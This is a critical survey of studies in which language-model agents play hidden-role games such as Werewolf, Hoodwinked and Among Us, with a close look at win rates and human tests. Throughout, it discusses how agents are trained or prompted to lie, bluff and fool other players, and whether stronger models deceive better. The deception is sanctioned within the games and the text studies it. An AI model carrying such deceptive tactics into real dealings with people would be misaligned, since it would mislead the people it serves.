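The agent never joined a human game in the 2023 test, so that test couldn't show how it would do in one. The 2024 test put agents into human games with 140 of its 160 participants, who formed 20 teams of seven. Each team played 30 games in a random order: ten with the full agent and six team members, ten with the plain agent and six team members, and ten with all seven people and no agent. Each agent played half its games on each side. The other 20 participants each played ten games with six copies of the full agent.

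The plain agent in this test was better than the 2023 agent of the same name because it kept the role deduction. Each row of the table gives the results for the player in the seventh seat.

| Seventh player | With six full agents: village / werewolf / overall | With six people: village / werewolf / overall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 25% / 61% / 42% | 29% / 54% / 42% |
| Full agent | 30% / 70% / 50% | 36% / 67% / 52% |
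| Person | 28% / 67% / 48% | 38% / 66% / 52% |

Among six people, the full agent and the seventh person both won 52% overall. The match is not very remarkable, because the human benchmark is 50% apart from luck. In games between seven people, the average person who plays equally often on each side wins half the time, for the same reason that a copy of the agent does among other copies. The reported human win rates of 38% and 66% add up to 104% only because they come from different games.

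This makes the test a little more precise, because the benchmark doesn't have to be estimated. The full agent's overall rate is based on 200 games, so its true value probably lies between about 45% and 58%. The agent may have been somewhat worse than the average participant or clearly better. The plain agent's range, about 35% to 48%, is entirely below the benchmark, so the test could detect a weak player. The two agents differ by ten points, just more than the margin of error of about nine points. Each team played with both agents, so neither agent had an advantage from the people it played with. But the games came from only 20 teams and so were not fully independent, which means the real uncertainty may be larger than these margins.

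Results for each side are less precise. The agent trailed the seventh person by two points on the village side and led by one on the werewolf side, each with a margin of error of about 13 points. Zelai Xu and colleagues also say that their agent did better than a person at a table of six copies, but they base that claim on gaps of two and three points.

A team's win rate can hide one player's weakness, especially on the village side, where the agent was one of five. Suppose five copies of some agent would win 25% of games as the village and five people would win 38%. If each player contributes equally to the side's log-odds of winning, replacing one person with that agent lowers the rate only to about 35%. A test of this size would almost certainly miss the difference. The agent may have played as well as a person, or it may have played noticeably worse while four people made up for it. On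 the werewolf side it was one of two, so its 67% win rate there is better evidence of how well it played.

The "human-level" result also depends on who the human players were. Participants were paid $10 an hour and had to be adults and fluent in English, but Zelai Xu and colleagues list no requirement that they had played Werewolf before. Matching this group is an achievement for an agent that had never trained with people, but experienced players might have been much harder to match. *Multi-agent KTO* later reported a 60% win rate for its agent against expert players.

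People also knew which player was the AI. They could have distrusted it from the start, ignored its arguments, or paid special attention to its votes. Any of these would have affected its results, and the all-human games cannot be used to measure the effect because no player in them was identified as an AI. The test is therefore informative about an agent that joins a game openly, but it gives no evidence on whether the agent could pass for a person.

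The setting suited the agent in other ways. Everyone communicated by text and spoke once a day in a fixed order. People read the same kind of game record that the agents received, including a list of permitted actions. In face-to-face games, players interrupt each other, ask follow-up questions and watch faces. Zelai Xu and colleagues acknowledge the loss of tone, expression and body language, and add that their agent's language and strategy may still differ from those of people. They also report two kinds of mistake that human players would probably notice. Werewolf agents sometimes revealed their role by accident, and sometimes contradicted an earlier lie, for example by claiming to be the doctor one day and saying the next day that they had no information from the night.

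The main result still holds. An agent trained without human game records did about as well as ordinary participants when it played with them, and a plain agent with the same role deduction did worse. The reason is less certain. The varied pool may have helped, but the agent may also have done well because it chose better votes and night targets, or because a model trained on human writing composed everything it said.

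### A successor that changes the model itself

The 2023 agent could choose only among moves generated by its language model, GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 never generated a good bluff, training could not produce one. Zelai Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this limit in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* with a method they call Latent Space Policy Optimization. It adjusts the weights of the language model itself, in this case Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model.

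Each round of training starts with 1,000 games between copies of the agent. A program converts the speeches into vectors and sorts similar ones into clusters. One cluster might hold speeches in which a werewolf poses as a villager, and another might hold speeches in which a werewolf claims to be the seer. Treating each cluster as a single move turns free conversation into a game with a short list of options.

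The researchers then look for good strategies in this smaller game with counterfactual regret minimization, a technique that strong poker programs use. For each move a, the program keeps a running total of how much better that move would have done than the current strategy:

Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + u(a) − u(σₜ).

Here u(σₜ) is the expected result of the current strategy in round t of the calculation, and u(a) is the expected result of choosing move a instead. Moves with a higher positive total become more likely. In two-player poker, this process approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. As with self-play training in general, that guarantee doesn't extend to Werewolf.

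In the last step, the researchers train the language model on pairs of its own speeches, using the regret totals to decide which speech in each pair is better. Zelai Xu, Gu and colleagues write that lower regret is preferable, but their formula implies the reverse, so the description probably contains a mistake or leaves out a change of sign. The retrained model then plays new games, which supply speeches for the next round.

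The speeches became more strategic. In the first round, one cluster contained speeches in which werewolves gave themselves away. That cluster later disappeared, and others emerged in which werewolves invented seer results or defended a teammate by blaming someone else. Seers began to ask the whole village to vote together against a werewolf they had found. Playing against the third-round version, the first version won 18% of games as the village and 54% as the werewolves, while the third won 27% and 73%.

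The advantage over the 2023 agent is much less clear. Against the new agent, the 2023 agent won 25% of games on the village side and 69% on the werewolf side, compared with 27% and 73% when the new agent played copies of itself. Each figure comes from 100 games, so the differences of two and four points could be luck. The conference summary of *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* says that the agent beats existing Werewolf agents, but these results don't establish that for the 2023 agent.

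Tests with people would have been more important for this agent than for the old one. Its training changes what the language model is likely to write, so copies that play each other can more easily develop conventions that other players wouldn't share. Nothing in the published speeches looks like a private code, but people might still find them odd or easy to see through.

Zelai Xu, Gu and colleagues report no win rates for games with people. They print two short exchanges as evidence that people can't easily trick the agent. In one, a person playing a villager promises to let the werewolves win if they reveal themselves, and the agent, a werewolf, calls the offer alarming and urges everyone to vote for that person. In the other, a person talks about the lovely weather and suggests a walk. The agent agrees about the weather but treats the remark as suspicious. Both replies are sensible, but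 the tricks are crude, and the researchers don't show how the untrained model would have answered them.

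## Other 2023 tests: a contest between programs, a small set of human games, and a text murder game

Others besides the two Tsinghua groups tested language models on hidden-role games in 2023. In a Japanese contest, programs from different developers played one another, and people graded the transcripts. A group at the University of Tokyo Hospital trained a small model on a few dozen human games, then entered it in new ones. Aidan O'Gara, at the University of Southern California, built a murder game in which language models played every part.

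### A contest graded on conversation

The AIWolf project has run contests for Werewolf programs since 2014. In one division, the programs exchange messages in a fixed code, and the program with the highest win rate takes first place. In the other, described in *AIWolfDial 2023* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2023), they talk in ordinary language. Six agents played in Japanese and three in English, and most used OpenAI's GPT models.

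Each game had five players: a werewolf, a seer, two villagers and a "possessed" player, who looks human to the seer but wins if the werewolf wins. After a round of greetings, the players had up to ten turns of talk each day before voting. With so few players, a game lasts at most two days.

Kano, Aranha and colleagues (2023) report in their slides for *AIWolfDial 2023* that the organizers ran only "a couple of games" each of same-model play and cross-play. People then graded the logs from 1 to 5 on natural wording, fit with the conversation, consistency between statements, consistency between words and actions, and variety, which included having a stable character. Four organizers who had not worked on the agents graded the Japanese games.

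| Japanese agent | Method | Actions match words | Variety | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sUper IL | GPT-4 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.01 |
| kanolab | GPT-4 | 3.50 | 4.15 | 3.78 |
| k2b ara | GPT-4, GPT-3 and BERT | 3.08 | 3.43 | 3.53 |
| k2b shigemura | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.35 |
| am | Hand-written rules | 3.80 | 2.10 | 3.22 |
| ChatWolf | Smaller model tuned on human games | 2.70 | 4.15 | 2.98 |

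Three fluent English speakers graded the English games, where MIV averaged 3.20, kanolab 2.86 and HowlGPT 2.46. Neither panel graded any games between people, so a score of 4 doesn't show how close an agent came to human conversation.

The top agent, sUper IL, used GPT-4 to talk but chose its votes, kills and seer checks at random. The judges still gave it the second-highest Japanese score for matching its actions to its words. Its random votes may have fit what it had said in the few games they read, or its fluent speech may have led them to overlook the votes. Either way, the score is weak evidence of whether an agent acted on its own arguments.

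One published game has this problem and several others. sUper IL, the seer, urged everyone to vote against k2b ara, the possessed player, who was also claiming to be the seer, but then voted against other players on both ballots. That night the werewolf, am, killed k2b ara, its only ally, and the next day it announced, "Wow, I'm a werewolf". Such a confession, usually called a power play, makes sense if the possessed player is still alive, because the two can then outvote the last villager. Here am faced two villagers, who could have eliminated it, but one of them, ChatWolf, voted against the other, and the werewolf won. The organizers gave am an award for its discussion and power plays.

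In the same game, k2b ara spoke of itself as if it were someone else and acted as if two players had claimed to be the seer when neither had. MIV's developers found that five copies of their agent playing together could spend a whole day on one small detail. Kano and colleagues concluded that the agents' sentences were much better than the year before, but doubted that the agents were working out roles by logic.

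The organizers chose not to calculate win rates in 2023, so the contest can't show whether win rates agree with human judgment. They had too few games and doubted that the agents understood one another well enough for winning to mean much. They also wanted to reward interesting games and good language, and pointed out that an agent could win without meaningful conversation, as the agent "am" arguably did.

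Later contests reported both judges' scores and win rates. In *AIWolfDial 2024*, Kano, Sahashi and colleagues (2024) give results for eight Japanese agents with 40 games each. The agent with the highest average score, 3.87, won 47.5% of its games, while one that averaged 3.07 won 60%. Across all eight, the correlation between average score and win rate works out to about 0.4, and it disappears without the one agent that came last on both. The score for matching actions to words correlated much more strongly with win rate, at about 0.9. That is plausible, but the margin of error on each win rate is about 15 percentage points, and chance tends to inflate the strongest of five correlations.

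The 2025 results were similar. In *AIWolfDial 2025* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), the judges' favorite in five-player games won 60% of the time and another agent won 67%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The two agents that people ranked lowest overall also won least often. Human judges may therefore spot bad players, but there is little evidence that they can rank the good ones.

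### Deep Wolf: learning from 32 human games

ChatWolf's developers had already built an agent that played with people. Shibata, Miki and Nakamura (2023) describe it in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding*, posted in February, seven months before the first Tsinghua study. They had 15 people play 48 five-player games by text chat in Japanese, with the same roles as in the contest. Because of memory limits, they trained the agent on only 32 of these games, translated into English. The village had won 16 of the 32.

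Deep Wolf's main component is a value network, a model that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The group made it by fine-tuning Longformer, a language model with about 140 million parameters that had already learned from English web text. The network reads the game so far, x, as one player would see it, together with a possible next action, y. From the final results of the training games it learns to estimate p(win | x, y). The agent then chooses

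ŷ = argmax_y p(win | x, y),

the action with the highest estimate. An action can be a vote, a night move or something to say. Deep Wolf doesn't write its own sentences. It chooses from about 100 per role that people had used in the recorded games, and never repeats one within a game.

The group expanded its data from 32 games to 32 × 5 × 24 = 3,840 logs by writing each game from all five players' points of view and renumbering the other four players in all 24 possible ways. The renumbering teaches the network that player numbers carry no meaning, but it adds no new arguments, bluffs or results. The network also kept confusing its own role and number, so the group built 20 separate networks, one for each combination of role and number. If each was trained only on logs of its own combination, a werewolf network learned from about six different games.

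Early in a game, the network gave the seer a high chance of winning and the werewolf a low one. Shibata and colleagues took this as a sign that its estimates were sound, because the village had won about 60% of the original 48 games. But each side had won half of the 32 training games, so a network that had learned accurately from them should have started near 50%. The early estimates favoring the village could just as well be an accident of training.

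For the test, one copy of Deep Wolf played with four people at a time, drawn from a group of 11.

| Role | Deep Wolf wins | People win in the same series |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 29% | 52% |
| Seer | 25% | 60% |
| Betrayer (the possessed player) | 44% | 45% |
| Villager | 56% | 55% |

The group concluded that Deep Wolf matched average players as a villager or betrayer and was significantly worse as a werewolf or seer. The group doesn't report how many games it ran or how it tested for significance. A win rate of 29% could be 2 wins in 7, and 25% could be 1 in 4. If Deep Wolf won 2 of 7 games as a werewolf, its true win rate in that role could be from about 4% to 71%.

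The pattern is still plausible. A seer has to persuade others of what it knows, and a lone werewolf has to survive suspicion. Both are hard to do with 100 borrowed sentences. Teammates can more easily make up for a weak villager.

People could also rescue Deep Wolf when it played the werewolf. In the one game the group published, Deep Wolf said it would vote for the seer but voted for its ally, the betrayer. On the second day it said only "Over", the signal that a player has finished talking, and the seer exposed it. The betrayer, played by a person, proposed a power play, in which the two would vote together, and they voted out the seer. A copy of Deep Wolf playing the betrayer could have proposed this only if a player in the recorded games had said something suitable.

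This study shows that a small model could play in a human game in early 2023 and sometimes be on the winning side. Measuring its skill in each role would have taken hundreds of test games, and learning a wide range of human play would have taken far more than 32 training games. A later data set, FanLang-9, has 18,800 games.

ChatWolf used a larger Japanese model, with about 7 billion parameters, tuned on the original logs of the same human games. It still didn't sound especially human. The contest judges gave it a joint-highest score for variety but the lowest scores for natural wording and for fit with the conversation. Most of its rivals used much stronger models, so the comparison doesn't show that the human data was unhelpful.

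### Hoodwinked: killers, witnesses and votes

In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), four players are locked in a house with a hallway and three other rooms. Three of them look for a key to escape. The fourth, the killer, can murder anyone in the same room, but everyone else in that room sees it. After each murder, the survivors make one statement each and then vote on whom to banish. An innocent player, unlike a villager in Werewolf, may therefore have seen who the killer is, and the others must decide whether to believe that player. The killer's prompt explicitly encourages lying: "Tonight, deception is your friend."

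O'Gara compared four models, listed here from weakest to strongest on standard tests: GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each game, one model played the killer and one played all the innocents. O'Gara ran 50 or 100 games for each of the 16 possible combinations.

Allowing discussion helped the innocents. When GPT-3.5 played every part, they banished the killer in 32% of games without discussion and 43% with it, over 100 games each. With Curie, the figure rose from 33% to 55%. Only Curie's increase is clearly larger than chance would explain, but He and colleagues later found the same pattern in Werewolf, where removing discussion helped the werewolves.

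O'Gara also looked for signs that the killer's lies worked. Curie's eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% with it, while GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses always voted correctly. The drop for Curie could mean that killers talked witnesses out of what they had seen. It could also be chance, because only about a fifth of murders across the experiment had a witness and the drop may come from a few dozen votes. Discussion also made the prompt longer, which could have lowered a weak model's accuracy whatever the killer said. Replacing the killer's denial with an irrelevant remark of the same length would have tested this.

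The claim that stronger models are better deceivers attracted the most interest. O'Gara compared pairs of models, each playing the killer against the same innocents, and the more advanced model avoided banishment more often in 18 of 24 comparisons.

| Innocent players | Banish killer Ada | Banish killer Curie | Banish killer GPT-3.5 | Banish killer GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
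| Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

As killers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than the two GPT-3 models, Ada and Curie, in all 16 comparisons. In the other eight comparisons, Curie against Ada and GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, the more advanced model did better only twice. This looks like one large step between two generations of models, and it is weak evidence that deception improves steadily with capability.

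The newer models were also better at catching killers. Averaged over all four killer models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 innocents banished the killer in about 55% of games, compared with 32% for the GPT-3 models. Games between copies of the same model, on the diagonal of the table, show little of either improvement because the killer and the innocents improved together.

O'Gara attributed the newer killers' success to persuasion. They murdered in front of witnesses about as often as weaker killers, but players who had seen nothing were less likely to vote for them in 19 of 24 comparisons. Some of the difference may instead come from basic competence at the game. In comments on an online post about *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara wrote that smaller models more often voted to banish themselves, and that the results could be read as a test of basic competence. A killer's vote against itself is more a mistake in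 playing the game than a failure of deception. Although the more advanced killers were better at avoiding banishment, they committed almost the same number of murders per game, 1.40 against 1.38, and let more innocents escape.

Later experiments used Among Us, a video game in which impostors kill crewmates trying to complete tasks. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, ran 2,054 games with 18 models and found that reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering, won much more often as impostors but were no better at catching them. This supports O'Gara's view that newer models are more dangerous killers, but it doesn't support the improvement in detection seen in Hoodwinked. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analyzed 1,100 games and found that agents mostly deceived by being vague, which rarely improved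 their win rate. Impostors can also win through well-timed kills, so their wins are an imperfect measure of lying.

O'Gara put the game online so that people could play against GPT-3.5, and planned to publish the results later. At first, a bug on the website recorded some votes for the wrong player. O'Gara fixed it and said it had not affected the paper's results, which came entirely from games between models.

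### People as judges and people as players

The contest's judges could say that a lie in a finished transcript sounded natural, but only a human player's vote can show whether it would have fooled that person. Players have to decide whom to trust during the game, and they can question an agent, ignore it or vote it out.

| Project | People as players | People as judges | Human games as data |
|---|---|---|---|
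| AIWolfDial 2023 | No | Yes, four for Japanese and three for English | Only for some agents, including ChatWolf |
| Deep Wolf | Yes, four with one agent | No | Yes, 32 games for training |
| Hoodwinked | Not in the published results | No | No |

The contest has continued to use people only as judges. In 2025 Kano and colleagues still listed a game with a human player as an idea for the future, and AIWolfDial's 2026 call for participation was again for agents that could talk with other AIs.

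## An agent trained on 18,800 games between people

In February 2024, Wu, Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent described an agent that had learned from 18,800 games between people. The developers of Deep Wolf, presented a year earlier, had 48 human games to work with. In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, the Tencent group combined imitation of people with self-play training, so that the agent could pick up human habits from the recordings and get better at winning through practice.

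The group tested the agent in games with nine agents and in games with eight agents and one person. The agents won less often as werewolves when a person was playing, and the group concluded that people saw through lies that had fooled other agents. But the people won no more often than the agents. These two findings are hard to reconcile, and the two sets of games differed in other ways too.

### The recordings

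The games come from Fanlang, an online platform where people play Werewolf by voice. Each game has three werewolves, three plain villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter, who can usually shoot another player when killed or voted out. The werewolves win by eliminating either all the plain villagers or all the special roles. As spectators, Wu and colleagues recorded about 7,000 hours of play, including about 6,000 hours of speech, and published the data set as FanLang-9.

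The werewolves won 50.7% of the games, so the rules were well balanced for these players. The recordings also contain tactics that Wu and colleagues found to be missing from untrained language models. For example, 15.7% of the werewolves' votes were against a teammate, which makes the two harder to link.

A speech-recognition program turned the audio into 260,000 written speeches, which average 90 seconds and 500 characters. Wu and colleagues tuned the program on 127 hours of annotated Werewolf speech, which reduced the share of wrong characters from 4.5% to 3.7%. An average speech still has about 18 errors, and an error in a player's number can change whom the speaker appears to accuse. When the group sorted the contents of the speeches into categories, 16% of the items had nothing to do with the game. In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticized the data for disconnected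 players, random moves and a lack of systematic human checking.

### A small network between two language models

The agent has three parts. The Listener, a language model, shortens each speech to under 200 words and then fills in a table of what the speaker said about each player, such as that player's role or whether to vote for them. It doesn't judge whether these statements are true. If Player 3, a werewolf, claims to be the seer and accuses Player 8, the table records both claims.

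The Thinker, a much smaller neural network, receives these tables along with the votes, deaths and other events of the game. It chooses the agent's votes and night moves, and decides what the agent should say by filling in a table of the same kind. The Presenter, again a language model, turns that table into a speech.

Unlike the 2023 agent of Zelai Xu and colleagues, the Thinker can select a bluff that the language model would never have generated. Wu and colleagues built a version of the older method in which GPT-4 proposed three tables and a trained network picked one. In games that mixed both agents with a third, the older method won 67.7% of the time as werewolves and 37.4% on the village side, while the new method won 75.2% and 41.6%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the rebuilt agent learned only from stored games while the Thinker also learned from new ones.

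Ten people who knew the game well compared speeches from different versions without knowing which had written them. They also marked obvious errors, such as a werewolf admitting to being one. When GPT-4 played a werewolf, 66.7% of its speeches were free of such errors without the Thinker and 96.2% with it. GPT-3.5 improved only from 24.8% to 28.6%, because it often failed to follow instructions not to incriminate itself. ChatGLM-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model that the group had fine-tuned on the human speeches, reached 96.2% with the Thinker, matching GPT-4.

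### Imitating people while practicing against agents

Some of the Thinker's training games were replays of human games, and others were new games between agents. Training tried to minimize a combined loss, a number that is lower when the network does better:

L = α · L_imitation + L_practice + β · L_roles.

The first term measures how well the Thinker predicts what people did:

L_imitation = −E[ln π(a | s)].

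Here s is a situation from a human game, a is what the person did, π(a | s) is the probability the Thinker gives that choice, and E means the average over the data. The loss is about 0.1 if the Thinker gives the person's choice a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives a probability of 0.1.

The second term comes from reinforcement learning in games between agents:

L_practice = −E[(π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)) · A(s, a)].

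The advantage, A(s, a), measures how much better a move turned out than the network had predicted. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely than they were under the previous policy, π_old, and makes the others less likely. The third term is lower when the Thinker gives high probabilities to the players' true roles. This encourages it to keep track of who is probably a werewolf, even when it has reason to say otherwise.

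The weight on imitation, α, fell from 0.1 to 0.01 during training. When Wu and colleagues let it fall to zero, the werewolves stopped claiming to be the seer. That claim is hard to maintain because the real seer can contradict it, and posing as a plain villager is easier to learn. Agents that practiced only against such werewolves would have little reason to doubt a player claiming to be the seer, which a human werewolf could exploit. A small amount of imitation preserved the bluff. The 2022 paper *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* had already kept practice close to human play in a similar way for the board game Diplomacy.

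The werewolves and the village had separate networks. Wu and colleagues wanted to keep the two sides evenly matched during training, but found that werewolves were much harder to train because they have to sound like villagers while working against them. The researchers therefore gave the werewolf network five rounds of training for every round they gave the village network.

The group trained four agents in parallel to keep play from settling into one pattern. On average, three players in a game used the newest networks and the other six used versions drawn at random from the last 500 saved. This gave the agents some variety, but they all learned from the same records of human games and the same rewards, so they may have varied much less than human players do.

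These practice games contained no language. Language models were too slow to produce enough games, so each table that the Thinker filled in went directly to the other players as if a Listener had extracted it from a speech. The agents therefore couldn't develop code phrases, though they could still develop conventions about which claims to make and when. They also got no practice with badly worded or misheard speeches.

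A werewolf gained 4 points for a win and lost 4 for a loss, while a village player gained or lost 2. Agents could earn many other rewards, including 2 points for a village player who voted for a werewolf and 1 for anyone who voted as announced. Werewolves also gained points when village-side agents became more likely to predict that they had an innocent role, at the highest rate when that role was the seer. This last reward trained werewolves to fool other agents, and the same behavior may not fool people.

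It's unclear whether training needs so many extra rewards. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* rewarded one player only for winning, and that player's win rate in Werewolf peaked at 88% during training but ended at about 38%. *One Model, All Roles* also rewarded only the result, yet its werewolves improved. Those that survived to the end posed as village-side roles more often than those voted out earlier.

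There is better evidence that practice partners matter. *Multi-agent KTO* started with a model that had imitated 331 games annotated by expert players. One copy then trained on games against itself and another on games with a varied group of models, using 20,000 training examples each. The self-play version won 62% against the original imitation model and 44% against GPT-4o, while the version with varied partners won 52% and 63%. Each did better than the other against an opponent it had practiced with, since the self-play version had practiced with the imitation model and the other with a group that included GPT-4o. *MultiMind* (2025) reverses the order, training first on games between agents and then on human games.

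### Reading games between people

Wu and colleagues tested how well the agent could follow human games before it played against anyone. They took 300 games from FanLang-9 and paused them at the first vote of each day, which gave about 1,200 decisions. Each model had to take the view of a plain villager, vote for the player most likely to be a werewolf, and guess who held the special roles. A random vote would pick a werewolf 3 times in 8.

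The human villagers' votes were the most accurate, and the Thinker came closest to them. It identified werewolves considerably better than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 working alone, which did no better than guessing. Its accuracy improved from one day to the next, while the GPT models' accuracy mostly fell, perhaps because they had trouble processing the growing record of speeches.

The people had an advantage, since they heard each other's voices and the models had only the speech recognition output. The comparison may also understate human skill, because it assumes that villagers always vote for the player they suspect most. So the Thinker had learned a good deal about catching human liars. But its votes couldn't affect the game and nobody had to believe anything it said, so the test doesn't show whether its own lies would work on people.

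### Fewer wins for the werewolves

Wu and colleagues next ran about 600 games with each of three groups of agents, drawing all nine players at random from the versions in the group. The first group contained GPT-3.5 with and without the Thinker, plus the fine-tuned ChatGLM with the Thinker. The second replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and the third contained all five versions.

For games with people, the group used only the two best versions, GPT-4 and ChatGLM, both with the Thinker, because the weaker versions had spoiled the game for human players by accidentally confessing. Thirteen people played 200 games in total. Each game had one person and eight agents, four of each version.

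| Players | GPT-4 with Thinker, wins as werewolf | ChatGLM with Thinker, wins as werewolf | All werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine agents, first group | – | 74.4% | about 65% |
| Nine agents, second group | 78.4% | 81.4% | about 78% |
| Nine agents, third group | 79.9% | 78.0% | about 72% |
| Eight agents and one person | 65.0% | 62.6% | about 63% |
| Nine people (FanLang-9) | – | – | 51% |

The last column of the agent rows is calculated from the published figures, using the fact that all the werewolves in a game win or lose together. For games of nine agents, the calculation assumes that each version played the werewolf equally often.

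The two best versions won 74–81% of their games as werewolves among agents and 63–65% when a person was playing. The drop is too large to be luck. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the people, who often suspected werewolves that might have convinced other agents. They point out, for example, that the werewolves tended to act as a group, such as by all voting for the same player. Human werewolves sometimes avoid this by voting against each other.

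Other results make this explanation plausible. In the first group of agents, GPT-3.5 without the Thinker won 53% of its games as a werewolf, although about three-quarters of its werewolf speeches in the earlier test had contained obvious errors. It often had better teammates, but villagers who noticed such errors should still have beaten it more often. The agent's design may also have hidden clues, because the Listener reduces each speech to a table and so removes the awkward wording that can make a person suspicious.

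Still, Wu and colleagues don't report how often the people or the agents in the same games voted for werewolves. Those figures would have been a much more direct test of their explanation than the win rate, which depends on all nine players.

The change of players is a serious problem for the comparison. Across the agent-only groups, the werewolves' overall win rate ranged from about 65% to 78%, and the lowest rate is close to the 63% in games with a person. Wu and colleagues say the second group's werewolves did so well mainly because GPT-4 without the Thinker was a cautious villager, reluctant to vote or use its powers. The games with people had no such villagers, which should have lowered the werewolves' win rate, but they also had no weak werewolves, which should have raised it. The agent-only results don't show which effect was larger.

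The agents in the human games also used a speech filter. The Listener checked each new speech against the Thinker's table, and the Presenter tried again if the speaker's claims about itself didn't match exactly. After too many failures, a program wrote the speech from fixed rules. The filter's overall effect is unknown. It should have helped the werewolves by blocking accidental confessions, but it may also have helped the village by making a seer's report more likely to come out correctly.

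It's also doubtful that one person could make so much difference. The person had one vote in nine and was on the village side in only about three-quarters of the games. In the first group of agents, a village-side player won about 29% of games if it was GPT-3.5 without the Thinker and 39% if it was ChatGLM with it, a gap of about ten points between a very weak villager and a strong one. If the two best versions would have won 78% as werewolves against a village of their own copies, the person would have had to lower that by 13 points while replacing an already strong villager. A persuasive person might manage it by changing other players' votes, but a smaller effect seems more likely.

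About 200 games played only by nine copies of the two best versions, with the filter on, would have provided a fair comparison.

### The people didn't win more

The people won 40.5% of their games, while GPT-4 with the Thinker won 46.9% and ChatGLM with the Thinker won 45.3%. All three rates are below 50% because six of the nine players are on the village side, which usually lost. Wu and colleagues concluded that people had no significant advantage and that the agents' speech and actions seemed to have no weaknesses that people could exploit.

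| Player | Village side | Werewolf side | Overall | Overall with equal shares of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Thinker | 37.3% | 65.0% | 46.9% | about 47% |
| ChatGLM with Thinker | 36.0% | 62.6% | 45.3% | about 45% |
| Person | 35.3% | 59.4% | 40.5% | about 43% |

People won less often partly because of the roles they were dealt. Their totals imply that they were werewolves in only about 43 of the 200 games, when random dealing would give about 67. Chance would almost never produce such a large shortfall, and Wu and colleagues don't explain it. Werewolves won more often, so the shortfall lowered the people's overall win rate. The last column of the table shows what each win rate would have been if every player had been a werewolf in one game out of three. The remaining gaps are two to four points, well within the margin of error of about seven points on the people's win rate.

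People therefore did about as well as the agents, or somewhat worse. When a person catches a werewolf and persuades the village, five agents win too, so this result doesn't prove that people failed to notice the werewolves.

A better test compares villages with and without the person. When the person was on the village side, all three werewolves were agents, and the village won 35.3% of about 157 games. When the person was a werewolf, all six village players were agents, and they won 40.6% of about 43 games. If people were much better than agents at catching these werewolves, the first figure should be higher, but it is lower. However, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points, and the person may have been a less convincing werewolf than an agent would have been.

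This comparison weakens both of the group's conclusions. It gives no sign that people caused the werewolves' lower win rate, but it is too imprecise to rule out a moderate human advantage. The claim that the agents have no exploitable weaknesses needs even more evidence. The 13 people each played about 15 of the 200 games, and Wu and colleagues don't report how skilled they were or whether they improved with experience, as people seemed to do against the agents of Zelai Xu and colleagues.

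A later test gives some support to the idea that these agents seem odd to people. *Multi-agent KTO* rebuilt the design of Wu and colleagues for a game with a guard instead of a hunter, and tested it in games with experienced human players. The players correctly judged whether it was a person or an AI 76.1% of the time, almost the same as for GPT-4o without special training. Recognizing an AI isn't the same as recognizing a werewolf, but the result shows that the agent hadn't learned to pass as a person. In games against other agents, the rebuilt version played well as the village but poorly as the werewolves, with overly aggressive tactics and contradictions. When a hunter replaced the guard, its trained policy no longer worked at all.

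Wu and colleagues didn't test one agent playing with eight people. They thought such games would be hard to evaluate because the players strongly affect each other and people vary widely in how they speak and what strategies they use. An agent trained on human games should be able to handle that same variety. In a game with eight people, an agent playing a werewolf couldn't win by fooling a village made up mostly of agents like itself.

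## Why skill against copies may fail with people: Overcooked and Diplomacy

An agent that practices against itself learns to deal with one kind of player. In chess, Go and poker, the skill carries over well enough that programs have beaten the best human players. It often carries over badly in games where players need each other's help. Researchers have measured this in Overcooked, a cooking game for two, and in Diplomacy, a board game of temporary alliances. Werewolf combines both situations, since its two sides compete but the players on each side have to cooperate.

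### Where practice against oneself is enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let x be the first player's strategy, which may include random choices, y the opponent's strategy, and u(x, y) the first player's average score. The first player can secure

v = max_x min_y u(x, y).

The inner minimum is the score after the opponent's most damaging reply to x. The outer maximum picks the x that makes this score highest. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the opponent can keep the first player's average score from exceeding v. An equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least v on average against anyone, so in a balanced game it doesn't lose on average. This guarantee covers people as well as copies, so an agent can learn such a strategy without seeing a human game.

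The guarantee limits losses, but it doesn't ensure that a player will exploit weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, perfectly random play only breaks even against an opponent who always picks rock.

The guarantee also requires a true equilibrium, which self-play training in a large game only approximates. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA for a two-player version of Diplomacy without using any human games. It averaged 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, who could practice against it first. But another program, trained only to beat DORA, won more than 85% of its games against DORA by exploiting weaknesses that the human players hadn't found.

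### Why one seat in Werewolf is different

A side in Werewolf would count as a single player if its members shared everything they knew. The werewolves nearly do, but the villagers can't share information without the werewolves hearing it too. Even if the villagers had a perfect joint strategy, the guarantee would hold only if all of them followed it, so it wouldn't protect an agent whose human teammates played differently.

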